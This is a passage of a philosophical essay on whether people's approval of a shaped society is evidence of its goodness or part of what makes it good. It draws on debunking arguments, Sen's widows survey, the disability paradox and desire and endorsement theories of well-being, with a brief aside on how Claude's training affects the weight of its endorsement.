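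How strongly dissent counts as evidence depends on why people dissent. Suppose that, in good and bad societies alike, another five people in every hundred object to whatever their teachers tell them. The probability that a given person dissents is then 0.06 in a good society and 0.08 in a bad one, and a single complaint lowers the probability that the society is good only to 0.43. Planners might even train a few people to complain constantly so that everyone would ignore the informative complaints.

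A census could tell 99 per cent approval from 97 per cent, but that difference would show whether a society is good only if the observer knew exactly how well the training works. An observer who is wrong about the training's success rate by two percentage points could mistake a bad society for a good one, and outsiders are unlikely to know the rate so precisely.

Anthropic, an AI company, faces this problem because it trains its Claude models with a document describing the values and behaviour it wants them to have. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), discounts Claude's endorsement of it because training helped to produce that endorsement. By the reasoning above, Claude's objections would be more informative than its agreement, unless training had also taught it when to object.

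### When shaping leaves room for the truth

The causal premise of a debunking argument must be stronger than the claim that an off-track process helped cause a belief. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. His musical limitations therefore help explain his belief, but they don't make it any less justified. Kahane concludes that an off-track process debunks a belief only if its role in explaining the belief leaves no room for processes that do track the truth.

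The planners' schools might leave such room. Suppose they teach a labourer to read, and the labourer checks the parish registers and finds that people in the lowest rank live as long as anyone else. The schooling explains why the labourer could read the registers, but not what they contained.

People can also find good reasons for a view they already hold. An inhabitant might be taught at six to approve of the ranks and then, at forty, seriously study societies without them and find good reasons to prefer ranks. If the approval now rests on those reasons, it no longer matters much that it began in school. Kahane calls this post hoc justification and distinguishes it from post hoc rationalization, in which off-track influences have also shaped the supposed reasons. To tell which has happened, an observer would want to know who wrote the histories the inhabitant studied and where the inhabitant's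 standards for comparing societies came from.

Careful reasoning doesn't help much if the planners supplied the premises. Kahane argues this against utilitarians who think that reason can extend our evolved concern for relatives to everyone, and that the resulting impartial concern escapes debunking. Suppose a man spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his back yard. A critic tells him that his own yard isn't special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, the critic's advice is no improvement. Similarly, a labourer trained to value obedience doesn't correct that training by concluding, after much thought, that total obedience would be better still.

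Planners who select temperaments don't need to influence anyone's reasoning. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people whatever experiences they wanted, has led many philosophers to reject the view that only pleasure matters. Kahane cites Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and that few of those students become professional philosophers. This makes the consensus among philosophers weaker evidence, even if no philosopher ever pressured a student. Similarly, each person in the planners' society might think independently about the ranks, but because the planners selected the inhabitants' temperaments, no one exists who would have reached a different answer.

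Most shaping is only partly successful, and it affects some opinions more than others. Kahane recommends lowering the justification of each belief in proportion to how much it was influenced, where that can be roughly estimated. An observer could also use this unevenness by asking about things the planners had no reason to shape opinions on. The planners wanted everyone to think the ranks just, but they may not have tried to influence opinions about the soup, or about whether overseers respect the weekly day of rest. Answers to such questions might be better evidence about life in the lowest rank than any number of declarations that the ranks are right.

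If shapers discovered that certain things were good and taught people to value them for that reason, those people's values would track what is good. Thomas Reid thought that natural beliefs similarly tracked the truth if a benevolent and all-knowing God had designed people to hold them. Agreement between peoples would also be harder to attribute to shaping if their shapers had worked separately and wanted different things.

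### What a debunker needs to know already

The epistemic premise is open to challenge. Anyone who calls the planners' training off track has to know that it does not lead people towards the truth about the ranks, and it isn't obvious how they could know this without already knowing something about whether the ranks are good.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova raises this difficulty for Sharon Street, who argues that if values are independent of our attitudes, evolution gives us no reason to trust our judgements about them. Street compares getting a belief about an American president from a history teacher, who is trying to pass on the truth, with getting it from a stage hypnotist, who may not care whether it is true. She thinks evolution resembles the hypnotist. Vavova agrees, but argues that it matters a great deal which principle we use to turn this comparison into an argument.

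One possible principle is that people should give up any belief that they have no good, independent reason to think true. Vavova objects that this would require people to give up far too many beliefs. People can check their eyes against their ears, but they can't show that all their senses are reliable without relying on at least one of them. A better principle is that people should give up a belief when they have good reason to think it mistaken. The debunker then has to produce evidence of error.

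Evidence of error requires some idea of what the truth is like. Vavova's example is racism. According to some evolutionary explanations, it was advantageous to be suspicious of people who looked different. Those who think evolution led people astray here can say so because they already believe racial discrimination is wrong. If they set aside all their moral beliefs at once, they could not tell whether the attitudes evolution favoured were right or wrong.

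Vavova draws from this a rule of thumb that the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the less potential strength it has. This implies that the most thorough shaping is the hardest for people inside a society to discover. If the planners have trained only opinions about rank, a labourer can use other beliefs, such as those about cruelty or fairness, to see that something is wrong. But if they have trained every value the labourer holds, a critic who asks the labourer to set all of those values aside leaves the labourer with nothing to judge the training by.

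The outside observer is in a better position, because the planners did not train the observer. The observer also has less to prove. To discount the labourers' approval, the observer has to show only that they would have approved whether or not the ranks were good, not that they are wrong about the ranks. Much of the evidence for that is historical, such as whether the planners revised the curriculum when people in the lowest rank fell ill or settled it before anyone had lived under the ranks.

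Even so, some of Vavova's difficulty remains. The figure of 0.97 is the probability that inhabitants would endorse a bad society, and nobody can estimate it without some view of what makes a society bad. If a society is bad only when its people are hungry and in pain, training might often fail to make them content, and their approval would keep some of its value as evidence. If a society can also be bad because it insults people who never notice the insult, training would easily make them content. Hersch objects to the evidential account that nobody can measure how reliable endorsement is without a theory of well-being, and this objection therefore applies to debunking endorsement too.

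Debunking arguments are stronger when people can recognise an error without deciding the larger question. Vavova gives the example of studies in which people judging job applicants from their CVs alone were much more likely to favour candidates with stereotypically white names than candidates with stereotypically black names, although the CVs were otherwise identical. Nearly everyone already agrees that a name has no bearing on how well someone would do a job, so the pattern shows that something is wrong even without a theory of where the bias came from. An observer could try something similar in the planners' society by describing the same rule to two groups of labourers, telling one group that it is their own country's rule and the other that it is a foreign country's. If the first group called the rule fair and the second called it cruel, the observer would have evidence that training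 had influenced their judgement, but not evidence of which answer was correct.

### Widows and widowers

No real population has lived under planners as effective as the imaginary ones. But researchers have often asked deprived people how they are doing, and the answers give some idea of how far approval can diverge from circumstances.

The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, just after a famine in Bengal. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) gives its location as the village of Singur. Many widows and widowers rated their own health in the survey. According to Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, 45.6 per cent of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. None of the widows chose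 "indifferent", which Sen regarded as the more subjective of the two categories. Yet widows in India tended to be particularly badly off for nutrition and basic health.

Sen argues that people who have long gone without something stop expecting it, and so stop resenting its absence. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he writes that severe inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived", and warns against treating a lack of protest as evidence of a lack of inequality. People who expect little can avoid a lot of disappointment by wanting little, but undernourishment harms them whether or not they would report it.

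Nussbaum adds that habit can also work in the other direction. Men used to a wife's care might feel unusually discontented after her death, so some of the difference may come from widowers who exaggerated. The answers alone show only that the two groups used the scale very differently. Separate knowledge of how widows lived justifies distrusting their answers in particular. The widows' answers also fit the asymmetry between assent and dissent. If nearly all widows said they were well whatever their condition, the investigators learned very little from that answer, but they had good reason to believe the few widows who said they were ill.

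Srinivasan and colleagues describe a similar pattern that Sen found when comparing whole regions. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longest lives, but also its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools and medical services, had one of the lowest rates. For the same diseases, people in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen interprets this to mean that education and medical care make people better at recognising when they are ill.

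Deprivation does not always stop people from reporting illness. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a 2009 analysis of Indian national surveys by Subramanian and colleagues, who expected less educated people to report less illness if Sen's account held for individuals. Instead, the odds of reporting sickness in the previous 15 days were about 2.5 times as high for people with no formal education as for those with post-secondary education. Both findings can be true, since less educated people may report more illness than their neighbours even in a state where everyone reports too little. Still, the misleading reports of the Singur widows do not show that deprived people's reports are worthless in general.

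Deliberate shaping can produce discontent too. Nussbaum talked to women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government awareness programme, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They would probably not have complained without the programme, and critics sometimes accuse such programmes of brainwashing. But this one drew their attention to water that anyone could test, and the women, who had by then experienced life before and after it, did not want to go back.

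People adjust their hopes to their circumstances all the time, and often they are better off for it. Nussbaum gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and children give up wanting to fly like birds. She thinks that to tell these adjustments apart from a widow's silence about her health, we need a theory of which goods matter most and what people have a right to. Such a theory is the sort of independent knowledge that Vavova thinks debunkers need.

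### Contentment that outsiders do not expect

Observers who attributed every surprising report of contentment to adaptation would never learn from people whose lives they had misjudged. Disability is the most discussed example. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have assumed their lives were undesirable.

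The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns against dismissing disabled people's answers as adaptation. One reason for caution is that it would be circular to treat these answers like the widows' and attribute them to lowered expectations. Someone who says that disabled people are content only because they have adapted to a bad life must already believe that the life is bad. If that belief comes from imagining how disability would feel, it is weaker evidence than disabled people's own testimony.

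Mistakes here can do serious harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* notes that the assumption that disability makes people badly off has contributed to decisions to deny disabled infants life-saving treatment, and to the practice of valuing disabled people's lives less. Disability advocates distinguish the effects of disability from those of exclusion, unemployment and institutions. A disabled person might truthfully report a good life and still have much to complain about.

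The interviews also differ from the Singur survey in how much the answers varied. Nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not describe their quality of life as good or excellent, which would be surprising if adaptation made people content regardless of how their lives were going. Griffith University's *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study that followed disabled people over time, found better quality of life among those with less severe disabilities, higher incomes and more education, and concluded that the disability paradox did not really hold up. That finding counts against the idea that severity makes no difference, but it is compatible with many severely disabled people having good lives. It also suggests that disabled people's reports respond to their circumstances, as they should if they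 are good evidence of how their lives are going.

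## Endorsement as part of what makes a future good

A labourer's approval of their world can benefit the labourer even when it is no evidence that the world is good. Many philosophers think that someone who badly wants to serve a lord, and gets to, is better off simply because they got what they wanted.

Philosophers who think people's attitudes are part of what makes their lives good disagree about how large a part. Desire theorists hold that well-being consists entirely in getting what one wants. Ronald Dworkin thought that a good life must also contain things worth wanting, but that these benefit a person only if that person endorses them. On a weaker view, endorsing a good thing makes it better but isn't necessary for it to be good.

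### Getting what one wants

*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes the simplest desire theory, which holds that it is good in itself for people to get what they want, and that the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. They need not feel satisfied. If a mother wants her son to survive a war and he does, she has got what she wanted even before she hears the news.

Economists came to this view from the evidential one. According to Heathwood, A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness and used people's desires to measure it indirectly in money. Later welfare economists treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that the "ultimate criterion" of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences.

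Desire theorists disagree about how to assess a whole life. One method is to add up the satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated ones. Another is to consider which life the person most wants to lead. Suppose a labourer of the lowest rank wants a hundred things in a day, such as more sleep and a dry coat, and gets only ten of them, but wants above all to live as that rank lives. This labourer is doing very well by the second method, but by the first, the wish for that kind of life is one strong desire to weigh against ninety frustrated ones. So a person's endorsement of their life as a whole settles how well off they are only under the second method. To make people well off by the first, the planners would also have to train them out of their unmet everyday desires.

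People sometimes want things that are bad for them. In Heathwood's example, someone longs for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that they have developed a severe cherry allergy. The usual remedy is to count only what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. Heathwood replies more simply that eating the pie is good in itself for someone who wants it, but will frustrate many later desires, including the desire not to feel sick.

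The usual remedy also creates a new problem. James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he were fully informed, but that giving it to him before he had acquired the taste would not benefit him. Similarly, a labourer who fully understood life without ranks might want it, but moving the actual labourer into it tomorrow might not benefit them. Desire theorists often respond by asking what the informed self would want for the uninformed one. But the informed self might despise the other's ignorance and wish them ill. Theorists can avoid this by stipulating that the informed self wants only what is good for the other, but that makes the theory circular, because it uses the idea of a person's good to explain what a person's good is.

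More information also doesn't always lead people to want better things. John Rawls imagined a very talented person whose only aim is to count blades of grass. Learning more about grass need not change that aim. Many desire theorists accept that the counting is good for this person, and add that we can still criticise it on moral or aesthetic grounds. Anyone who accepts that the counting is good for this person will find it hard to deny that the labourers' lives are good for them, provided the labourers really are getting what they want.

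Desire theories give less support to counting the labourers' approval of their society as part of what makes it good. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of them again. The stranger does recover, but it is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life better. A desire theorist could count only desires about the person's own life, but it is hard to say which those are. A soldier's desire to die for others is about the soldier's own life, but satisfying it does not seem to benefit the soldier. A labourer's wish that the ranks last another thousand years looks much like Parfit's wish for the stranger.

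### Goods that leave people cold

The main argument for counting people's attitudes as part of what makes something good for them is that a supposed good seems not to benefit someone who finds no appeal in it. Peter Railton (1986) held that nothing is good for people unless it connects with something they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive" if they were rational and aware. Dale Dorsey calls an idea of this kind the "Deeply Plausible Thought". Suppose reformers move a labourer out of the lowest rank and into a free town, with a house and a vote. If the labourer sees no value in any of this, even after years of trying, it is hard to say how the reformers have helped.

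This argument is a challenge to the view that friendship and knowledge are good for people regardless of their attitudes. Heathwood notes that nearly everybody wants these things, so a desire theorist can explain why they appear to be good for everybody. The theories differ only about the rare person who has no interest in them. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that friendship and knowledge don't benefit this person as that they do.

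Railton's principle concerns what people would find attractive if they were rational and aware, not what they endorse now, so the free town might pass the test even while the labourer hates the idea of it. The principle also gives only a necessary condition. Even if a thing must appeal to people to benefit them, it might appeal to them and be worthless. So although the ranks appeal to the labourers, the principle gives no reason to think the ranks are good for them. It does give reformers a reason not to assume that freedom would be good for them.

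### Dworkin's endorsement condition

In *Foundations of Liberal Equality*, his Tanner Lectures published in 1990, Dworkin contrasted two views of how endorsement matters. On the additive view, achievements and relationships have value of their own, and a person's endorsement adds to it. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin preferred, nothing contributes to the value of a person's life, except as a means, unless that person endorses it. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) recounts Dworkin's example of a misanthrope whom other people love but who thinks their love worthless. Their love still improves the misanthrope's life on the additive view, though less than it would if the misanthrope valued it, but does not improve it at all on the constitutive view.

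Will Kymlicka defended a similar condition: "My life only goes better if I am leading it from the inside" (quoted in Sládeček 2021, *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*). Kymlicka inferred that a government defeats its own purpose if it tries to improve people's lives by overriding their beliefs about value.

Unlike desire theorists, Dworkin thought that people can wholeheartedly endorse a poor life. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, explains that for Dworkin, living well means responding in the right way to the right challenge. Living well is a kind of performance in which both quality and motive matter. Playing the piano well may improve the life of someone who values it, but someone convinced that being a couch potato improves their life may be wrong.

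The three views agree about good things that people endorse, but disagree when something is valuable but not endorsed, or endorsed but not valuable. In the table, "valuable" means having independent value, and for a desire theorist "endorsed" means wanted.

| View | Valuable and endorsed | Valuable but not endorsed | Worthless but endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire theory | Benefits the person | No benefit | Benefits the person |
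| Dworkin's constitutive view | Benefits the person | No benefit | No benefit |
| Additive view | Benefits the person, more than without endorsement | Benefits the person | No benefit, if endorsement only adds to existing value |

The labourers in the planners' society meet Dworkin's condition, since they believe that theirs is the right life for them. But Dworkin also thought that justice helps determine what the right challenge is. A good response to life depends on one's circumstances. A life of courtly virtue might have been very good in twelfth-century Bohemia, but would not be in Brooklyn now. In Dworkin's view, people with an unjust share of resources face the wrong challenge, which makes their lives worse. He did not think this makes a life worthless, and allowed that Michelangelo, whom the Medici paid out of unjust wealth, might have had a very good one. So if the ranks give the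 labourers an unfair share, their lives are worse for it, even if they fully approve.

Dworkin was less clear about how far people can be wrong about their own good. *Foundations of Liberal Equality* distinguishes volitional interests, roughly what people happen to want, from critical interests, roughly what they ought to want. *Dworkin on the Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1995) notes that critical interests seem to presuppose a standard independent of the person's beliefs, but all of Dworkin's explicit definitions mention those beliefs. If the labourers cannot be mistaken about their critical interests, Dworkin's view is closer to a desire theory than the table suggests.

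### Disowned masterpieces

Thomas Hurka distinguished a strong and a weak reading of Kymlicka's claim. On the strong reading, an activity has no value unless the person doing it endorses it. On the weak reading, it can have value without endorsement, but endorsement adds to that value. Hurka thought the strong reading absurd, because people can do excellent work and think it worthless. Sládeček mentions Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who withheld masterpieces from the public because they were dissatisfied with them.

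Kymlicka wanted to show that governments should stay neutral about how people live. Hurka replied that the weak reading cannot show this, because on that reading an excellent activity people do not endorse may be better for them than a trivial one they love.

A defender of the strong reading could say that Kafka's novels are valuable to readers but did not make Kafka's life better for him. Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, rejects this reply. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* describes Arneson's example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks that if two lives differed only in that one contained excellent poetry, most people would judge that life better for the person living it, even if that person disagreed.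 Samantha would be better off still if she valued her poem. But people can refuse to endorse something for a bad reason or for no reason, and Arneson does not see why such a refusal should cancel the good.

Arneson changes the example to test weaker conditions. Samantha also loves someone who loves her in return, but she holds a Stoic philosophy on which attachment to others makes a life worse. She neither wants nor endorses the relationship, and is equally detached from everything else of value in her life. She is happy because she gets plenty of pleasure from other things. Arneson finds it implausible that the relationship does not benefit her, and concludes that people can benefit from a good without wanting or enjoying it. This case is less convincing than the poem. Loving someone involves caring about them, so a defender of the endorsement condition could say that Samantha endorses the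 relationship in practice and rejects it only in theory.

If Arneson is right, the planners' society could contain goods that its inhabitants have learned to despise. A labourer who sings beautifully might have a better life for it, despite being taught that singing is vanity. Arneson's explanation for the appeal of the endorsement condition is that people usually get more out of things they value, and they easily mistake this fact about psychology for a truth about what value is.

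*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* accepts Arneson's verdict on the poem but argues that he goes too far. It proposes that an objective good benefits a person unless they would reject it after clear and informed reflection. On this view, a person still benefits from a good if they are indifferent to it or reject it the way Samantha does. But suppose a government promotes the nuclear family because intimate relationships are good for people. A person who understands that way of living, and on reflection finds no meaning in it, would not benefit from it.

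The essay argues that Arneson cannot keep attitudes out of his list of goods, because the list includes autonomy, which he defines as pursuing and achieving goals that one has adopted after reflective scrutiny. Endorsement is therefore part of one item on the list. Arneson could reply that autonomy is only one good among several, and that a person who lacks it can still benefit from the others. The essay treats the difference between making endorsement part of one good and requiring it for every good as merely formal, but the difference seems important, because it determines whether Samantha's poem does her any good.

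The proposal is also hard to apply to the planners' society. After careful reflection, the labourers might reject equality. Under the essay's proposal, their rejection would not count if it came from a distortion such as an unexamined prejudice, or if they had lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances. The proposal aims to identify distortions without judging whether people's reasons are correct. But, as with Fumagalli's informed preferences, a labourer can meet this standard while reasoning from values the planners supplied. To call those values a distortion, an observer would need either a view about which values are correct or a rule about how people may come to hold them.

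### People who change their minds

Views on which things benefit people only if they endorse them must also specify when the endorsement has to occur. Clayton mentions Dworkin's example of a child whose parents insist on piano lessons, and who later accepts that the lessons made life go better. The later endorsement seems to count in favour of the lessons. But suppose a monk gladly spends forty years in prayer and loses his faith a week before he dies. If only people's latest attitude counts, his forty years of prayer had no value. If only their attitude at the time counts, those years keep their value, but the piano lessons had none, even if the adult is grateful for them.

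Counting either attitude as enough would give a plausible answer in both cases, but it would also mean approving of any life that rulers force on people who eventually give in. Requiring both attitudes would rule out the lessons as well as the prayer. The additive view has less trouble here, because a change of mind affects only the value that endorsement adds.

If later endorsement counts, rulers who want to improve people's lives have a reason to change what those people value. Clayton argues that Dworkin's condition is compatible with government subsidies for worthwhile activities, since subsidies force nobody and may lead people to value better things. According to Sládeček, Arneson goes further and suggests that coercion might push people who would otherwise drift between goals into a life they come to affirm. Dworkin's condition implies that reformers cannot benefit the labourers by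 forcing them into the free town against their convictions. It does not by itself rule out re-educating them first, roughly as the planners did in the opposite direction, but Dworkin has a separate requirement that excludes manipulated endorsement.

Sládeček objects to coercion on other grounds. Hurka imagined a philosopher whose wife makes him read philosophy when he would rather watch television, and who may come to be glad of it. Sládeček replies that someone might accept this from a wife but would rightly object if the police came to turn off the television. That is a good reason to deny the state such powers, but it does not show that the philosopher would be worse off if the police succeeded.

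### From one life to a population

Dworkin and Kymlicka wrote about what makes a life good for the person living it. Judging a whole future requires a way to derive an overall verdict from many people's attitudes toward their own lives.

On these views, people's endorsement contributes only to the value of their own lives. A noble's approval of the labourers' lives does not make those lives better for the labourers. If ninety-five people in a hundred endorse their lives, Dworkin's condition allows those ninety-five to benefit from what their lives contain, but their endorsement cannot satisfy the condition for the other five. Infants and many animals are a harder case, because they have no opinion of their lives as a whole. If endorsement has to be a judgement, Dworkin's condition implies that nothing is good in itself for a dog. Desire theories avoid this result, because a dog can want things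 such as food.

Earlier people also have attitudes to the future. The planners wanted the ranks to last for centuries, and on a desire theory that counts every desire, the ranks' survival benefits the planners long after their deaths. Parfit's example of the stranger is a reason to doubt this. If we should set the planners' wishes aside, we are left with the inhabitants' attitudes, but the inhabitants of different possible futures may have different values.

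Krister Bykvist examined a one-person version of this problem in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010). Suppose you are deciding whether to marry, and you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. Suppose also that your preferences determine what is good for you, and that you must prefer whichever life is better for you. Then single life is better for you if you marry, and married life is better for you if you stay single, so there is no stable answer to which life is better for you.

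Bykvist concludes that your feelings about a life count only if you have them while leading it. Suppose you rate lives on a scale where zero is indifference. If you were married, you would rate married life at 4 and single life at 6. If you were single, you would rate single life at 2 and married life at 5. Bykvist's rule compares the 4 with the 2, your ratings of each life while living it. Married life is therefore better for you, even though you would rate single life higher if you were married.

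A similar problem arises for populations. Suppose that in one future everyone lives under the planners' ranks and has the values the planners taught, while in another everyone has grown up without ranks. These are the average ratings on the same scale.

| Who gives the rating | Future with ranks | Future without ranks |
|---|---|---|
| People in the future with ranks | 6 | 1 |
| People in the future without ranks | −5 | 8 |

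Each population prefers its own world, so asking whether the inhabitants approve produces a tie. By the first population's values, the future with ranks scores 6 and the one without scores 1. By the second population's values, they score −5 and 8. If we extend Bykvist's rule to populations, we count only each population's score for its own future, so the future without ranks wins by 8 to 6. But the planners could raise the 6 to a 9 by teaching people to love the ranks more. The future with ranks would then win, although nobody in it had gained any food, rest or freedom.

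The comparison also assumes that both populations use the scale the same way. If the planners teach restraint while the other society encourages enthusiasm, people who answer 6 in the planners' society might be as satisfied as people who answer 8 in the other.

Bykvist's example also has the advantage of concerning a single person who will lead one life or the other, so it makes sense to ask which is better for that person. The two futures, however, may have no inhabitants in common, especially if the planners select temperaments. In that case nobody would be better off in one future than in the other, because nobody would exist in both.

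### Good for them and good overall

Suppose the labourers' lives are good for them because they endorse those lives. To conclude that their future is good because they endorse it, we must also assume that a future is better, other things being equal, if the lives in it are good for the people who live them. Few philosophers would deny this, but we need more than this assumption to compare futures with different people in them. Suppose the future with ranks has ten billion inhabitants and the one without has five billion, and treat the ratings of 6 and 8 as measures of how well each person's life goes. The future with ranks has the larger total, 60 billion to 40 billion, but the future without ranks has the higher average. We can't determine from people's endorsement whether the total or the average matters more.

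We would also need to know what else makes a future good or bad. Arneson points out that a perfectly moral and altruistic life could be pure hell for the person living it. A life can also be good for the person living it and terrible for others. Velleman holds that some values benefit nobody. He thinks that to be valuable is to be something people ought to value in some way, for instance by admiring or loving it. On that account, the labourers' valuing their society does not settle whether they ought to value it.

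Someone could try to avoid these steps by claiming that the inhabitants' endorsement makes their society good directly, rather than by improving their lives. The labourers, however, endorse the ranks partly because they believe the ranks are just. Liking a job can make it better for the person who does it, but it is much harder to see how believing that hereditary ranks are just could make them just.

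## Whether debunking reaches endorsement that counts in itself

Once we know that the planners trained the labourers to approve of the ranks, the labourers' approval is almost no evidence that the ranks are good. But if fulfilling a labourer's wish to serve a lord itself makes the labourer's life better, it isn't obvious that the source of the wish matters.

### Attitudes with nothing to track

The argument that debunking doesn't undermine endorsement that counts in itself starts from Kahane's point that debunking a belief about value seems to assume objectivism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them. Anti-objectivists think that value comes from people's deepest concerns. On their view, there is no further fact for these concerns to match, so nobody can object that evolution, or a school, failed to direct them toward such a fact.

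If the labourers' wants help determine what is good for them, those wants are more like the dial on a thermostat than the thermometer with the stuck needle. The thermometer was faulty because the room had a temperature that didn't depend on the reading. A thermostat's dial sets the temperature, so discovering that a stranger turned it is no reason to think it is inaccurate.

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains away many of the intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. Kahane points out that Bernard Williams, who opposed utilitarianism and rejected objectivism, had no reason to be persuaded by this. Oddly, though, Williams might have had to change his moral views if he had come to accept objectivism. Similarly, two observers who knew the same facts about the planners could disagree about what the labourers' training undermines, only because they disagreed about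 what value is.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used the link between debunking and objectivism to argue that value depends on attitudes. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value, since creatures that saw a threat to their lives as a reason to approach it would have tended to die early. Street says that realists, who believe in truths about value that don't depend on attitudes, have to explain how this influence relates to those truths. If the two are unrelated, our values could be right only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truths, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. On her hypothesis, we have certain values because they led our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not those values are true.

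People who think that value depends on attitudes can accept this explanation without difficulty. On their view, breaking a bone is bad because natural selection made us take it to be bad and the judgement holds up against the rest of what we value. Value is a function of the attitudes we have, Street writes, "however we originally came to have them." Street applies this to an artificially produced attitude in an example where a miracle drug has made a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. The patient would be right to treat the loss of the sensation as a small reason against letting the leg heal, although the need to walk outweighs it.

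Street adds that causes other than evolution can raise the same dilemma. Any cause does so if it influenced people's values widely enough to threaten scepticism and the best explanation of its influence doesn't mention independent truths about value. The planners' training meets both conditions, because it shaped most of what the labourers care about and an observer can explain that influence by what the planners wanted.

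The labourers could still be mistaken. On the sort of view that Street describes, a person's judgement is mistaken if it would not survive a thorough comparison with their other values. A labourer who thinks that foreigners deserve worse treatment, but also that nobody should suffer for where they were born, may therefore be wrong by their own standards. But if the planners did their work carefully, the labourers' values would seldom conflict, and their approval of the ranks would probably survive the comparison.

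### Objective morality, desire-based well-being

Many people will think Street's view goes too far, because it covers morality as well as well-being. If labourers' values all favour the ranks, the view seems to give them no reason to regard the ranks as unjust. Someone might think that the ranks could be unjust however many people approve of them, but that what people want helps determine what is good for them. They would then need to treat morality differently from well-being.

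A dispute about utilitarianism shows how this might work. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution debunks the belief that people may favour themselves and their families, but not universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally, because natural selection would hardly have favoured it. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that this principle gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. He adds that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as easily as it explains favouritism, so if the explanation debunks one, it also debunks the other. The beliefs about well-being most likely to survive are ones that evolution would not have encouraged, such as the belief that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation. Utilitarians could keep the belief that pain is bad by giving up objectivism, but Kahane thinks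 that universal benevolence would then be very hard to defend, since people's actual sentiments are far from impartial.

A utilitarian can try to escape the debunking argument by being an objectivist about morality and a desire theorist about well-being. On this view, everyone's good matters equally whatever anyone thinks, but what is good for each person depends on what that person wants. Evolution gave people a desire to avoid pain, and they know they have this desire, so they are right to believe that pain is bad for them. If evolution had given them a desire for pain instead, pain would have been good for them, and they would have been right to believe that it was.

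On this combined view, the match between the belief and the truth is no coincidence. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, explains that beliefs can reliably match facts that do not cause them if a third factor is responsible for both. Realists have used third-factor accounts to answer Street, but desire theories have the same structure. The planners' training gives a labourer the desire to serve, and that desire both leads the labourer to believe that service is good for them and makes it good for them.

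Treating well-being differently from morality could be merely a convenient way to avoid scepticism. If evolution explained religious belief without any reference to God, believers could not rescue their faith by claiming that facts about God depend on how believers feel. A desire theory of well-being therefore needs an independent justification. Railton's idea that a good must have some appeal for the person it benefits provides some support. This idea has no counterpart in morality, since we can find out whether torture is wrong without asking what the torturer wants.

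On this combined view, the labourers' desires and likings are immune to debunking insofar as they make the labourers' lives good, but their belief that the ranks are just is not. On Dworkin's constitutive view, even less is immune, because endorsing a life benefits people only if the life has independent value. The labourers' belief that serving a lord has such value is as open to debunking as any other belief about an independent fact.

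### Beliefs behind the endorsement

People usually have reasons for approving of their lives, and some of these reasons are factual. Suppose the labourers approve of the ranks partly because their schoolbooks describe an earlier age, without ranks, in which most people starved. Whether they starved doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, so the case for immunity doesn't apply to this belief.

Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, imagines someone who hears a lot about Jupiter's moon Europa from an eminent astrobiologist, then finds out that the astrobiologist is a prankster who enjoys misleading non-scientists. A labourer is in the same position after learning that the planners told historians to write whatever made the ranks attractive. The labourer no longer has good reason to believe the famine happened, and approval based on that belief becomes less rational.

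It doesn't follow that the approval has stopped making the labourer's life better. On the simplest desire theory, a desire that rests on a mistake still counts while the person has it. Desire theories that count only what people would want if they knew the facts are less generous to the labourer, but on them what matters is whether the labourer's beliefs are true, not whether they are justified. The two can come apart:

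- The famine really happened, but the historians included it only because it suited the planners. The labourer's belief is unjustified but true. With full information the labourer would still believe in the famine, and might approve of the ranks just as much.
- Honest and careful historians mistakenly concluded that there was a famine. The labourer's belief is justified but false. With full information the labourer might stop approving, and in that case the present approval doesn't count.

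So even on an informed desire theory, debunking the labourer's history only gives an observer a reason to find out what really happened. It also doesn't affect any part of the approval that never rested on history. A labourer who simply loves working with horses would probably love it just as much after reading a more accurate history.

### Wishes that do not fit

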